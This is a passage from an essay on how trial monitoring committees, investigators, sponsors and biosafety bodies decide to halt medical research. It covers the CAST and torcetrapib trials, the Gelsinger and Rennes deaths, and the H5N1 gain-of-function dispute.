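The committee recommended dropping both drugs and told the institute the same day. The investigators heard the next day. After the last reports arrived, the count was 63 deaths and cardiac arrests on the drugs and 26 on placebo.

About eleven weeks passed between the centre's warning and the recommendation, and patients kept taking the drugs during that time. At least 11 more of them died suddenly between the September and April meetings, though some would have died anyway. The checks in March were necessary, but it is less clear why the committee needed to wait for its scheduled meeting once it had the answers. The committee also had to consider the 200,000 people outside the trial. DeMets and Friedman argue that unconvincing data might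 have left medical practice unchanged and put even more patients at risk.

After the announcement, patients learned of the deaths from newspapers and television. Their doctors, who knew no more than they did, were furious. The Ohio State Medical Association considered an emergency resolution asking agencies to inform physicians first. According to Maloney, the government's position was that reaching doctors separately would have taken several months and might have led to more deaths.

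The committee recommended a partial stop, with moricizine alone continuing in a redesigned trial. Moricizine suppressed extra beats less well than the other drugs, so fewer patients were on it, and the few deaths slightly favoured it over its placebo. All patients had previously received a drug in the first two weeks of treatment, so nobody could tell whether early deaths were unusual. The redesign added a placebo to those two weeks. It also sought patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias and allowed a higher dose, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a summary of both stages.

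The placebo comparison in those two weeks mattered most. In April 1991 the committee saw that 12 patients in one early group had died suddenly, compared with three in the other. It opened the codes and found that the 12 had been taking moricizine. The six most recent deaths were all among patients taking the drug. But the deaths had not reached the advisory limit for harm, and the committee voted to continue and meet again in three months. By July the count was 15 to three, the chance that the main trial would show a benefit had fallen below 10%, and the committee recommended ending it. The final count was 17 to three.

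This delay is more troubling than the one in 1988, because the members now knew which arm was which, two similar drugs had killed patients, and the chance of finding a benefit was already below 30%. Although they were outsiders with no stake in moricizine, and had the authority to act before the limit was reached, they still wanted more evidence than they perhaps needed.

### Torcetrapib

The torcetrapib trial is a better test of whether a company will take advice it dislikes. Pfizer had spent nearly $1 billion on the drug, which raises HDL, or "good" cholesterol. The company's patents on older drugs were expiring, and it hoped torcetrapib would bring in several billion dollars a year in sales. On Thursday, 30 November 2006, its chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, told investors that torcetrapib could be among the most important new heart drugs in decades.

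A trial called ILLUMINATE was then comparing torcetrapib plus Lipitor, Pfizer's best-selling cholesterol drug, with Lipitor alone. It had 15,067 participants and a planned follow-up of about four and a half years, according to *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*. An independent committee compared deaths in the two arms every month and other outcomes, such as strokes and heart attacks, every quarter. Nobody inside Pfizer could see these comparisons.

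Berenson (2006) reconstructed the next two days in the New York Times article *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer*. On Friday evening the committee called to recommend stopping the trial. Eighty-two patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other arm, and heart failure and other problems showed a similar pattern. John LaMattina, Pfizer's chief scientist, heard the news at 7 a.m. on Saturday and called Kindler. The company's senior leaders were on a conference call by 8 a.m. and decided to stop less than three hours later. That afternoon Pfizer began telling hospitals and clinics to take patients off the drug. It informed the FDA at 4 p.m. and the public shortly after nine.

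Pfizer therefore made its decision well under a day after the warning. The gap may have been even shorter, because the committee notified Pfizer early on Saturday morning, according to an FDA statement reported by DAIC (2006). The committee's recommendation concerned a single trial, but according to a study report in the EU Clinical Trials Register, Pfizer ended all clinical development of the drug the same day.

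By the rough formula, 82 and 51 differ by 2.7 standard errors. Median follow-up was 550 days when the trial ended, about a third of what was planned. If follow-up time is a fair guide to a trial's progress, an O'Brien-Fleming limit at that stage would have been about 3.5, so a benefit the same size as the harm that ended the trial would not have been enough to stop it.

The torcetrapib trial was halted faster than the earlier trial for several reasons. The committee checked deaths every month, so it did not have to wait half a year for its next meeting. Its members knew which arm was doing worse. No doctor outside a trial was prescribing the drug, so there was no established practice to overturn. And people at Pfizer with the power to decide could be on the telephone within an hour.

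Pfizer's compliance does not show that advice is always as good as an order, because the company had little to gain by refusing. Berenson reported that the committee thought the numbers could not possibly reverse, so the drug had almost no prospect of approval. Merck had faced a wave of lawsuits after withdrawing its painkiller Vioxx two years earlier over heart attacks and strokes, but deaths in a trial exposed Pfizer to no such product liability suits. An executive who cared only about money would also have stopped the trial. An advisory body faces a harder case when the danger is uncertain and the product may still succeed.

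The monitoring committee did prevent a long argument about the evidence. Philip Barter, who chaired the trial's steering committee, called the findings a surprise in light of earlier results, according to CBS News. If Pfizer's scientists had followed the death count from month to month, they would have had many chances to explain a gradual rise. Instead, the monitoring committee, which had no reason to exaggerate, gave them its conclusion two days after their chief executive had publicly praised the drug.

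### Early results that faded

Committees can also protect a trial from stopping too soon. AML12, a British trial in acute myeloid leukaemia, compared four courses of chemotherapy with five. Early in the trial, the fifth course appeared to cut the risk of death by about half, and the difference was statistically significant. Keith Wheatley and David Clayton reported in 2003 that the monitoring committee thought one extra course was unlikely to do so much good, and let the trial continue. The advantage shrank as more patients enrolled. Once the comparison included more than a thousand patients, slightly more deaths had occurred among those assigned to five courses than among those assigned to four.

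If the committee had recommended stopping, doctors would probably have started giving patients an extra course of a very toxic treatment for no benefit. Continuing took some courage, because the members had to accept that patients assigned to four courses might be dying for lack of a fifth. They relied on their knowledge of leukaemia as well as on the formula, which is one reason DeMets and colleagues insist on judgement alongside statistics in the standard casebook.

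AML12 is an example of a general problem. Results fluctuate during a trial, and a trial that ends when they look best will tend to overstate the benefit. Bassler, Briel and colleagues measured this effect in a 2010 JAMA paper that compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same 63 questions that were not. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. For example, if the full-length trials found that a drug reduced the risk of a heart attack by 10%, a stopped trial would typically report a reduction of about 36%, since 0.9 × 0.71 = 0.64. The exaggeration was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events, and formal stopping rules did not remove it. For 39 of the 63 questions, the pooled results of the trials that were not stopped early showed no significant benefit.

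Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes objected in the same journal that the comparison was unfair. Trials stop early when chance has inflated their results, so the remaining trials include more whose results chance has lowered. Comparing the two groups therefore gives a gap larger than the bias in either. The objection is sound, and the figure of 0.71 is best read as an upper estimate of the bias. Even so, in small trials that stop after a few dozen events, a lucky run can account for most of the effect.

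Trials that are stopped because of deaths likewise tend to overstate how dangerous the drug was. This matters less for the decision to stop, since patients have no reason to take even a somewhat harmful drug, than for other researchers' later decisions about whether to test a related drug.

### Committees and sponsors that held on

It is hard to establish how often committees wait too long. *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention*, by DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, covers nine trials in which a treatment did harm, eight of which ended early. But these were teaching cases, many of them written by people who had taken part, and they are weak evidence of how the average committee behaves.

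In a well-known contrasting case, the monitoring committee let a trial continue. The trial, VIGOR, compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen. In November 1999 the committee saw that 79 of about 4,000 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, against 41 of a similar number on naproxen, according to a timeline that NPR, the US public broadcaster, published in 2007. The gap was 3.5 standard errors, wider than the one that ended the torcetrapib trial. The committee voted to continue. VIGOR was designed to show that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach, and on that question the drug was succeeding. The trial had no placebo arm, so the gap could also be explained by naproxen protecting the heart, as Merck argued when it published the results. Vioxx reached a very large number of patients before Merck withdrew it in 2004.

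Sponsors' refusals to stop a trial are harder to trace. A committee's recommendation stays confidential while the trial continues. The European Medicines Agency advises sponsors to report a refusal to regulators, but does not say they must tell the public. The published record does not show how often companies have refused to stop.

In at least one prominent case, a committee took a complaint about a sponsor to the government, though it concerned a press release. In March 2021 the committee monitoring AstraZeneca's covid vaccine trial in the United States told government officials that the company might have used outdated data when it announced its results. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made the complaint public within hours, and AstraZeneca issued revised figures two days later. A company that ignored a warning about patients' safety could expect at least as much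 trouble if the committee was willing to complain.

Sponsors can also stop a trial that ought to continue. CONVINCE tested a blood pressure drug in more than 16,000 people, but the company behind it closed the trial two years early for commercial reasons, as Henry Black and colleagues reported in JAMA in 2003. The participants had accepted the risks of an experiment that could no longer properly answer its question. An advisory committee can neither prevent this nor force a company to stop a trial it wants to continue.

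## Two drug trials in which those in charge of dosing held the stop decision

In an early-stage drug trial, researchers treat a few people at a time and raise the dose from one group to the next. A bad reaction can develop within hours, and the doctors who gave the last dose usually decide whether to give the next one. Two such trials, at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) in 1999 and in Rennes, France, in 2016, each ended in a death. Officials later concluded that the people in charge of each trial had continued when they should have paused.

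### Jesse Gelsinger and the trial at Penn

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a partial form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, a rare inherited disorder in which the liver cannot process ammonia properly. The complete form usually kills in infancy. Gelsinger mostly controlled his with drugs and a low-protein diet, although he had fallen into a coma in December 1998. Researchers at Penn hoped to treat the disorder by using an adenovirus, a type of virus that often causes colds, to carry a working copy of the gene into the liver. They had altered the virus so it could not multiply.

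The trial tested only safety, and participants could not expect to benefit. Steinbrook reports in *The Gelsinger Case* that each received a single two-hour infusion into the artery that supplies the liver. The researchers planned six dose levels with three or four people at each, and the highest dose was 300 times the lowest.

The trial's stop rule required the team to suspend the study at once and notify the FDA if a participant developed "grade III" toxicity, a severe reaction, as The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Gov't suspends U. gene therapy research* (2000) reported. Two participants on lower doses had liver reactions that serious, but the team neither halted the trial nor promptly told the agency. Gelsinger, the second person to get the highest dose, received his infusion on 13 September 1999. About 18 hours later he was confused and jaundiced. He died on 17 September of an overwhelming immune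 reaction to the virus.

FDA inspectors found other failings. On the day of the infusion, Gelsinger's liver was working too poorly for him to qualify for the trial. The researchers had agreed to exclude more people at risk of liver damage but had not made the change. They were also slow to report that monkeys had died after receiving a similar virus at about 15 times Gelsinger's dose. In January 2000 the FDA closed all clinical trials at Penn's Institute for Human Gene Therapy.

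Following the entry criteria would have kept Gelsinger out of the trial that day. Following the stop rule might not have, because the FDA might have looked at two temporary reactions and let the trial continue. But the researchers would have had to wait for the FDA to decide.

### The investigators' account

The researchers conceded in December 1999 that they should have told the FDA sooner about the two reactions, but said nobody could have predicted Gelsinger's, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn researchers admit lapses in gene study* (1999). They had some grounds for saying his reaction was unpredictable, since none of the earlier reactions had threatened anyone's life and the first person to receive the highest dose had recovered. Monkeys given the same dose for their weight had suffered only minor liver damage. In The Scientist's *Investigators ponder what went wrong*, Mark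 Batshaw, one of the trial's leaders, compared the sudden change to "falling off a cliff".

This defence is plausible with regard to the death, but weaker against the charge of ignoring the stop rule, because such rules exist to halt a trial before anyone can tell how bad the next reaction will be.

The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Gene-Therapy Researchers Probe Patient's Death* reports that James Wilson, who directed the institute, also said his team had sent the FDA written data on every patient's liver toxicity months before Gelsinger's treatment. If so, a body with the power to stop the trial had the evidence, and the trial went on anyway. A regulator can more easily leave a written report unread for a while than ignore a phone call saying that the trial has stopped.

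### Money and the decision to continue

Wilson had helped found Genovo, a company that held the rights to market his gene-transfer discoveries. Steinbrook reports that by 1999 Genovo was giving the institute more than $4 million a year. Wilson and his immediate family owned 30% of the company, and Penn owned 3.2%. Wilson was also both a co-investigator in the trial and its sponsor. Normally investigators report problems to a separate sponsor, which has its own duty to act on them.

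In 1995 the university's conflict-of-interest committee had already asked how Wilson could make unbiased decisions about research in which he had a financial interest. It made his shares non-voting and barred him from Genovo's scientific advisory board. These measures limited his influence over the company, but he kept his share of any profits and his role in the research, where a conflict of interest could hurt a patient.

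Penn said Wilson had no part in recruiting or treating participants or obtaining their consent. The FDA replied that he was still the responsible leader and had attended meetings where the team discussed possible participants and changes to the protocol. Wilson said the prospect of financial gain "played no role in any clinical decisions".

Steinbrook's account does not prove otherwise. After Gelsinger's death, US agencies reminded gene-transfer researchers that they had to report adverse events, and the National Institutes of Health soon received nearly 700 reports, including some about earlier deaths. Late reporting was evidently common in the field, and stakes as large as Wilson's are unlikely to explain all of it. Confidence in the treatment or administrative carelessness could also have delayed reports.

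It is still sensible to take such decisions away from people with a financial stake, because participants and regulators cannot see what motivated a decision. Paul Gelsinger, Jesse's father, defended the researchers for months. He wrote in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Seeking justice for my son* (2009) that he changed his mind after learning how much they had left out, including the monkeys' deaths. One sentence in the consent form disclosed that Wilson, Penn and Genovo had a financial interest in a successful outcome. Such a disclosure was unusual at the time, but it did not indicate how large that interest was. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in August 2000, Wilson was due to receive shares worth about $13.5 million and Penn about $1.4 million, though the shares later lost much of their value.

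In February 2005 the researchers and their institutions settled a civil case with the US government, which alleged that they had made false statements to federal agencies and ethics boards and had failed to obtain proper consent. The alleged statements dated from July 1998 to September 1999, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac. Penn agreed to pay $517,496, and Children's National Medical Center, where Batshaw worked, agreed to pay $514,622. None of the researchers or institutions admitted the allegations. Wilson could not sponsor an FDA-regulated trial, or take part without restriction in research on people, until February 2010. He also had to write an article about the trial's lessons, published as *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency* (2009). Batshaw and Steven Raper, the principal investigator, accepted lighter restrictions.

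Under tightened rules, Penn has since 2003 generally barred researchers from running a clinical trial if they own rights to the product or hold significant equity in the sponsor, which for a listed company means more than $10,000 or 5% of the shares. The university can make exceptions in "compelling circumstances", and an inventor who knows the treatment better than anyone else is an obvious candidate.

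### The trial in Rennes

In January 2016 the French company Biotrial was testing the drug BIA 10-2474 for its Portuguese developer, Bial. The drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's cannabis-like substances, and Bial hoped it might treat conditions from anxiety to chronic pain. The participants were healthy people who were paid and could not benefit medically.

In *Enquête sur des incidents graves*, two government inspectors, d'Autume and Duhamel (2016), reconstructed what happened. Sixty-four people had taken part in tests of single doses of up to 100 mg, without serious reactions. The trial then moved to daily doses for ten days, in groups of eight, with six people receiving the drug and two a placebo. Groups on 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 mg finished without a serious reaction. The next group began taking 50 mg on Wednesday 6 January.

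The protocol required Bial and Biotrial to stop raising the dose if at least four of the eight people in a group had the same kind of "severe" reaction to the drug, meaning one that kept them from their normal activities. This was a lenient standard, since only six of the eight received the drug. The protocol had no instructions for a "serious" reaction, which is worse because it threatens life or puts someone in hospital. It also did not specify when to stop dosing a group that had already started.

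The timeline below combines the inspectors' findings with chronologies they received from Biotrial and the Rennes university hospital. The Glasgow score measures consciousness from 3 to 15, and doctors generally treat 8 or less as a coma.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| **Sunday 10 January** | |
| 08:00 | The eight volunteers take their fifth dose. |
| 09:00–12:00 | One man has two bouts of minor symptoms, which pass. In hindsight, the second might have pointed to the nervous system. |
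| 18:30 | He wakes from a three-hour sleep, and the other volunteers alert staff to his condition. The duty doctor finds alarming signs. |
| 18:56 | The duty doctor reaches the investigator on call, who asks for another examination half an hour later. |
| 19:54 | The investigator consults a colleague, and they decide to send the man to hospital. |
| 20:40 | The doctor who will supervise the next morning's doses learns of the transfer. |
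| 21:28 | The man arrives at the hospital. |
| About 22:00 | The hospital, short of beds, asks whether Biotrial could take him back for observation. The duty doctor refuses. |
| **Monday 11 January** | |
| 05:12 | His Glasgow score is 14. |
| 07:30 | Hospital staff call the neurology resident back. |
| 07:55 | Biotrial's night doctor hands over to the doctor supervising the doses and mentions the refusal. |
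| 08:00 | The other seven volunteers start taking their sixth dose. |
| About 09:00 | Biotrial telephones the hospital for news. The man is having a scan, and a doctor will call back. |
| 09:56 | His Glasgow score is 8. |
| 10:00 | A hospital doctor calls Biotrial with a diagnosis and asks about the drug. |
| About 12:00 | The principal investigator visits intensive care and hears that the drug may be the cause. |
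| Afternoon | Biotrial confirms that the man had taken the drug, not the placebo. Bial and Biotrial halt dosing. |
| **Thursday 14 January** | |
| 16:49 | Biotrial sends the French drug regulator an urgent email reporting the serious reactions. |

The man died on 17 January. Four of the other five volunteers on the drug developed neurological problems, and the fifth had no symptoms.

### Who could have withheld the sixth dose

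Several people could have withheld Monday's doses. The protocol allowed the investigator or the sponsor, Bial, to stop a group or the whole trial at any time. The doctor supervising the doses had known about the transfer to hospital since the previous evening. The investigator on call had ordered the transfer, and Biotrial's letter to the hospital mentioned a possible link to the drug. The principal investigator was not yet on site at 8 a.m. but could have given an instruction by telephone. Biotrial's chronology does not mention Bial until Monday afternoon.

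None of them knew how the man was because nobody had asked, though the hospital was less than a kilometre away. "Nobody asked themselves the question," one member of the team told the inspectors, and another said that they had expected him to come back. But the night doctor had refused to take him back because Biotrial could not monitor him properly.

The volunteers could also have stopped, since each had the right to withdraw at any time. But Biotrial gave them the dose without telling them anything about the man's condition or asking whether they still consented. D'Autume and Duhamel counted the failures to seek news of his condition and to renew consent as two major breaches. They counted a third for the delay in informing the regulator, which might have needed to protect people in trials of similar drugs.

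The inspectors first made these criticisms in an interim report, *Note d'étape* (2016), and Biotrial rejected them. Biotrial argued that the hospital's doctors had a duty to keep it informed, that no rule obliged it to make enquiries, and that at 8 a.m. nobody had established what was wrong or whether the drug had caused it. The inspectors replied that the investigator was responsible for protecting the volunteers, which included making enquiries.

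Biotrial was right that no specific rule told it what to do. That makes Rennes different from Penn, where the researchers did not follow an existing stop rule. Rennes also fits poorly with the view that late stops result from people's attachment to their work. There is no sign that anyone at Biotrial weighed the danger and decided to continue, and giving the next dose required no decision because it was already on the schedule.

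### A committee or a rule

An independent committee would almost certainly not have prevented the sixth dose. The ambulance arrived on a Sunday night, about eleven hours before that dose was due at 8 a.m., and d'Autume and Duhamel thought it practically impossible to obtain a committee's opinion in that time. Even a decision as fast as Pfizer's overnight halt of the torcetrapib trial would have come too late.

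A single outside doctor on call could have answered faster, but someone at Biotrial would have had to phone first. Anyone there who had thought the morning doses needed a second opinion would probably have called the hospital too. Giving an outsider the authority to stop the trial would have achieved little without something to trigger its use.

A written rule could have been that trigger, but its wording would have mattered. If the rule had only required Biotrial to call the hospital before the next dose, the hospital staff could have reported at 7:45 that the man had had a worrying night, that a neurologist had been called back and that a scan had been urgently requested. The inspectors considered this enough to suspend dosing. But the man's last recorded Glasgow score, 14, was close to normal, and a team that expected him back might have found it reassuring.

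A safer default would have been to give no further doses until doctors knew what was wrong and had good reason to rule out the drug. By 10 a.m. the hospital had called with a diagnosis, and by noon its doctors suspected the drug. Waiting until then would have meant a delay of only a few hours and perhaps some spoiled measurements.

The rule would not have saved the man who died, since he fell ill after his fifth dose and never took a sixth. It is unclear whether it would have spared the others. One of them, who later developed the same kind of brain lesions, reported on Tuesday that his symptoms had begun on Friday 8 January. The damage may already have begun by Monday morning, and the inspectors did not establish how much the sixth dose added to it.

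### The slower decision about the dose

Bial and Biotrial jointly decided to give all six people 50 mg a day, which exposed them to danger, although 5 or 10 mg was probably enough to block the enzyme completely. They had doubled the dose at each earlier step, but this time they multiplied it by 2.5. They did this before measuring how the drug built up in the blood of the group on 20 mg, and they did not dose one volunteer before the rest. d'Autume and Duhamel thought this was not cautious enough, although it broke no rule.

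An independent committee would have had time to review this choice, because nineteen days passed between the end of the 20 mg group's treatment and the start of the 50 mg group's. It could have asked for the missing blood measurements or a smaller dose increase. It might also have paid more attention to the headaches and disturbed vision that some volunteers had reported at 10 mg.

It is less clear that a committee would have objected. Those symptoms had not recurred at 20 mg, animal studies had shown no warning signs, and people had tolerated a single dose of 100 mg. Even after the accident, Bial's experts maintained that the dose had looked safe based on the available data. The national regulator and a regional ethics committee had both approved the trial without commenting on how fast the dose would rise.

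The ethics committee's independence was doubtful. Biotrial had submitted 55 of the 72 drug trials the committee reviewed from 2013 to 2015, and the committee's website directed people who wanted to join early-stage trials to the company. This was legal, but the inspectors warned that such familiarity could make a committee less vigilant. A committee can become used to approving the same company's work even if it has no financial stake in the trials. French law already provided for assigning trials to ethics committees at random, but the government had not yet issued the decree needed to implement this.

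### Rules after Rennes

France acted quickly on the gap in the protocol. A health ministry circular of 1 March 2016 requires the immediate suspension of a first trial in humans after a serious adverse event, and notice to the authorities without delay. The sponsor and investigator must then produce evidence that it is safe to resume. The rule will cause some unnecessary stops, for example if a volunteer goes to hospital after a road accident, but these can be short.

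The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, revised in 2017, recommends unambiguous stop rules for each part of an early trial, including for a group already being treated. In trials on healthy volunteers, dosing should stop immediately after one serious reaction that is at least possibly related to the drug, or after severe reactions in two people in the same group. The Rennes protocol had required severe reactions in four people, and that rule governed only whether to raise the dose. The guideline also recommends reviewing each group's results before treating the next.

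Under the guideline, one person in each group should also receive the drug before the others, including in groups that take repeated doses. How much this protects the others depends on the interval. If one volunteer in Rennes had started a day early and fallen ill after five doses, the others would already have taken four. Sparing them every dose would have required a five-day gap. The first volunteer may also happen to tolerate the drug well. At Penn, the person treated before Gelsinger at the same dose recovered, which made the dose look safer than it was.

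Someone, usually the investigator, still has to judge whether a reaction is "possibly related" to the drug. Biotrial acknowledged a possible link when it sent the man to hospital, but later defended the Monday doses by saying that nobody had established a link. The French rule leaves less room for this argument because it does not depend on an opinion about the cause.

Who should decide whether a suspended trial restarts remains contentious. Under the European guideline, a trial can resume without the regulator's approval if it meets conditions written into the protocol beforehand. Otherwise, the sponsor must submit a formal amendment. d'Autume and Duhamel considered giving every restart decision to the regulator, which would protect volunteers best but could hold up harmless trials. They also considered requiring an independent committee's consent, but thought this would take too long. They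 preferred to let the sponsor and investigator lift the suspension themselves, provided they documented their reasons and informed the regulator at once so that it could intervene.

They saw only a small risk that a company would delay sending a sick volunteer to hospital to avoid a suspension. This may be too optimistic, given that the bankers hesitated to report bad loans, although a patient's decline is harder to hide. Their preferred arrangement also relies on the people running the trial to tell the regulator promptly. The researchers at Penn did not do this promptly, and Biotrial reported three days late.

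## Biosafety committees and the dispute over transmissible bird flu

The volunteers at Penn and in Rennes had at least agreed to take part in an experiment, but a virus that escapes from a laboratory can infect people who have never heard of the research. In the United States, a local biosafety committee reviews such work, and it has almost all of its power before the experiment starts.

The system grew out of a voluntary halt. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. Scientists appear to have complied. They agreed at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February that most of the work could go ahead with suitable containment. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main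 US funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on that approach.

### What a biosafety committee can do

The NIH guidelines require any institution that receives NIH money for research with engineered genes to set up a committee of at least five people. At least two must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. Members may not review a project they work on or have a direct financial interest in.

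The institution chooses the members of its biosafety committee. Tennessee Tech's *IBC Charter* gives the choice to the university's president, who can reappoint members every three years. At UNT Health, a university in Texas, the vice-president for research appoints them. People in that post are usually also responsible for bringing in more grants.

Before an experiment starts, the lead scientist proposes a containment level, from 1 for harmless organisms to 4 for the most dangerous. The biosafety committee independently assesses the containment, facilities, procedures and staff training, and the work cannot begin without its approval. It also reviews gene-therapy trials like the one in which Jesse Gelsinger died. Under the guidelines, the committee judges only whether the laboratory can do the work safely, not whether the result would be worth the risk.

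The list also omits the power to suspend work that has begun. Many universities grant that power in their own charters, but they don't have to. By contrast, federal regulations give the ethics committees that protect human research subjects explicit authority to suspend or end their approval of a study. During an experiment, a biosafety committee's main power is to approve or reject changes to the protocol. NIH can suspend funding for a project that breaks the rules and for all other work with engineered genes at the same institution.

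The committee periodically reviews ongoing work and sees the changes that scientists propose, but it doesn't receive experimental results as they come in. A biological safety officer also inspects high-containment laboratories. Scientists must report significant accidents and violations within 30 days, or immediately if someone in a high-containment laboratory may have been exposed.

A data monitoring committee cannot order a halt, but it sees the deaths in each arm of a trial every few months. A biosafety committee can refuse permission before anyone has spent years on the project, when little work is lost, but it has to decide when everyone knows least about what the experiment will produce. Halting the experiment later achieves less, because a dangerous virus it has already produced is still in the freezer and someone has to guard or destroy it. In a drug trial, patients who stop taking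 a harmful drug are no longer exposed to it.

### The bird flu experiments

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it has rarely spread between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced viruses derived from H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets because flu affects them much as it does people. NIH had funded both teams.

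Both projects had gone through local review. The biosafety committee at Wisconsin reviewed Kawaoka's work. Fouchier needed a Dutch government permit for work with modified viruses, and NIH accepts the host country's rules for research abroad. These reviews dealt mainly with containment. The first U.S. national review devoted to the danger of the results came after both teams had made their viruses and written their papers.

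The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts who advise the US government on research that others could misuse, reviewed the papers. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish them without the details needed to repeat the work. The board could not compel anyone, but the journals held the papers back while the discussion went on.

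In March 2012 the board met again to consider revised versions. Sharing the missing details only with scientists who needed them had proved impractical, so the members had to choose between full publication and none. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that Francis Collins, the director of NIH, and Anthony Fauci, whose office had paid for the research, were among the officials who argued for publication. The board supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, found the public health argument compelling but afterwards asked himself, "what if something bad does happen?"

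Another member, Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH that the agenda and speakers had been chosen to produce that result, which NIH denied. The members did have new information, including Fouchier's clarification that ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. Still, an advisory body is poorly served when it hears the case for publication from the officials who funded the work. A data monitoring committee, by contrast, asks the sponsor to leave the room before it discusses the results.

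The Dutch government imposed the only legally binding hold on either paper. It ruled that Fouchier needed an export licence, under rules meant to stop the spread of weapons, before he could send his manuscript to an American journal. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. By then the virus had existed for many months, so none of these decisions could have stopped anyone from making it.

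### The researchers' moratorium

On 20 January 2012, while the papers were on hold, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary pause of 60 days. They agreed not to do experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, or any with viruses that already did. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments and the public discuss it. They extended the pause after a meeting at the World Health Organization in February, and it lasted until 23 January 2013.

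Scientists can start such a pause in days, without waiting for a law. This one covered laboratories in several countries, which no single government's order could have done. There is no public sign that any signatory broke it.

The two leading teams also gave up little by pausing, since they had finished their most important experiments and were waiting to publish them. Berg and his colleagues had asked for more in 1974, when they wanted scientists to hold off on experiments that had not yet been done. The 2012 signatories kept the restart decision for themselves. When they ended the pause, they wrote that its aims had been met in some countries, and that laboratories elsewhere should wait until their governments had settled the conditions. The United States was still working on its rules and published criteria for funding such work a month later, so scientists with American funding had to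 wait. Fouchier could resume sooner with money from other sources.

The moratorium therefore suited a dispute in which the scientists themselves wanted a pause. It would have been much less useful against a laboratory that wanted to continue, because nobody had the authority to make it stop.

### Stopping research by withholding money

The next halt followed a series of accidents unrelated to Fouchier's or Kawaoka's work. In June 2014 dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, were potentially exposed to anthrax. In July workers found six old vials of smallpox virus in a storage room at NIH, and news broke that the CDC had shipped a dangerous flu virus by mistake.

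That October the White House announced that it would not fund new projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. Such work is one kind of "gain-of-function" research, a loose term for experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities. The government could refuse new grants, but it only asked scientists with existing grants or private money to pause.

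Collins later said that the pause had effectively halted 21 projects and that NIH had since made exceptions for ten of them. Some of those ten may not have needed to be stopped, though officials can also grant exceptions for urgent research, such as work on MERS during an outbreak. Other scientists lost time on work well outside the intended target. Undark reports that Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins University, had to stop all his work on seasonal flu. He was not proposing to create a new virus, and he suspects that reviewers misunderstood the project.

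The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, introduced a review of individual grant proposals. Critics complained that the review was largely secret and ignored work without federal funding, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2022). The government cleared new experiments by Kawaoka and Fouchier without announcing it, and *Science* broke the news in February 2019.

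The review could also end a project by taking too long. One researcher told Undark, on condition of anonymity, about applying to NIH in February 2022 to study mutations in the covid virus. The team had already made weakened versions of the virus with its university's approval. NIH's experts thought the proposal worth funding but sent it for special review. The researcher spent hundreds of hours on documents that had no template, and submitted them in January 2024. The committee rejected the proposal that July, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. This is one side's account, and the mutated virus did make animals sicker than the weakened version without the mutations. But if the experiment was too dangerous, the reviewers could have said so two years earlier.

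The halts and controls in this dispute differed in whom they could reach:

| Measure | Whom it could stop | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' pause, 2012–13 | Researchers who chose to join | Voluntary |
| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Applicants for new federal grants | Condition of funding |
| Same pause, existing grants and private money | Researchers who agreed to the request | Voluntary |
| NIH guidelines | Institutions that receive NIH money for such research | Condition of funding |
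| Dutch export licence, 2012 | Anyone sending controlled information abroad | Law |
| US select agent rules | Anyone in the US holding a listed pathogen | Law |

The NIH guidelines cover all research with engineered genes at any institution that receives NIH money for such work, including projects that someone else funds. A university that ignored them in one privately funded laboratory could lose grants across the campus, but a company without federal money has no such funding to lose.

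The select agent rules, which control a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, bind everyone. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in the laboratory, and the university did not report it to the CDC for about a year. In 2007 the CDC ordered the university to halt all its work with listed agents, and it also decided when the work could resume. The university later paid a $1 million fine. But the list names particular organisms, so the rules may not cover a new one that is just as dangerous.

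### How large is the risk?

Virologists who defend the bird flu experiments argue that knowing which changes let a virus spread helps health officials recognise a threatening strain in nature. Kawaoka said the work had already shown that countries should keep stockpiles of bird flu vaccine. Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, argued more broadly that nobody can tell in advance where the next useful result will come from. That is true of much research, but it would justify almost any experiment, so a committee can't use it to choose between them.

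The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch doubts the benefits. He noted that one mutation crippled a common flu strain in the laboratory but later helped that strain's descendants spread around the world. A laboratory finding about one strain may therefore mislead people watching for another.

In 2014 Lipsitch and Alison Galvani published an estimate of the risk in *PLOS Medicine*. They took a rate of about two accidental infections per 1,000 years of work in a US high-containment laboratory. Ten laboratories working for ten years make 100 laboratory-years, so the chance of at least one infection is

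1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

If one infection in ten led to widespread transmission, the chance of an outbreak over the decade would be nearly 2%. Because the virus could kill millions, the expected harm would be enormous.

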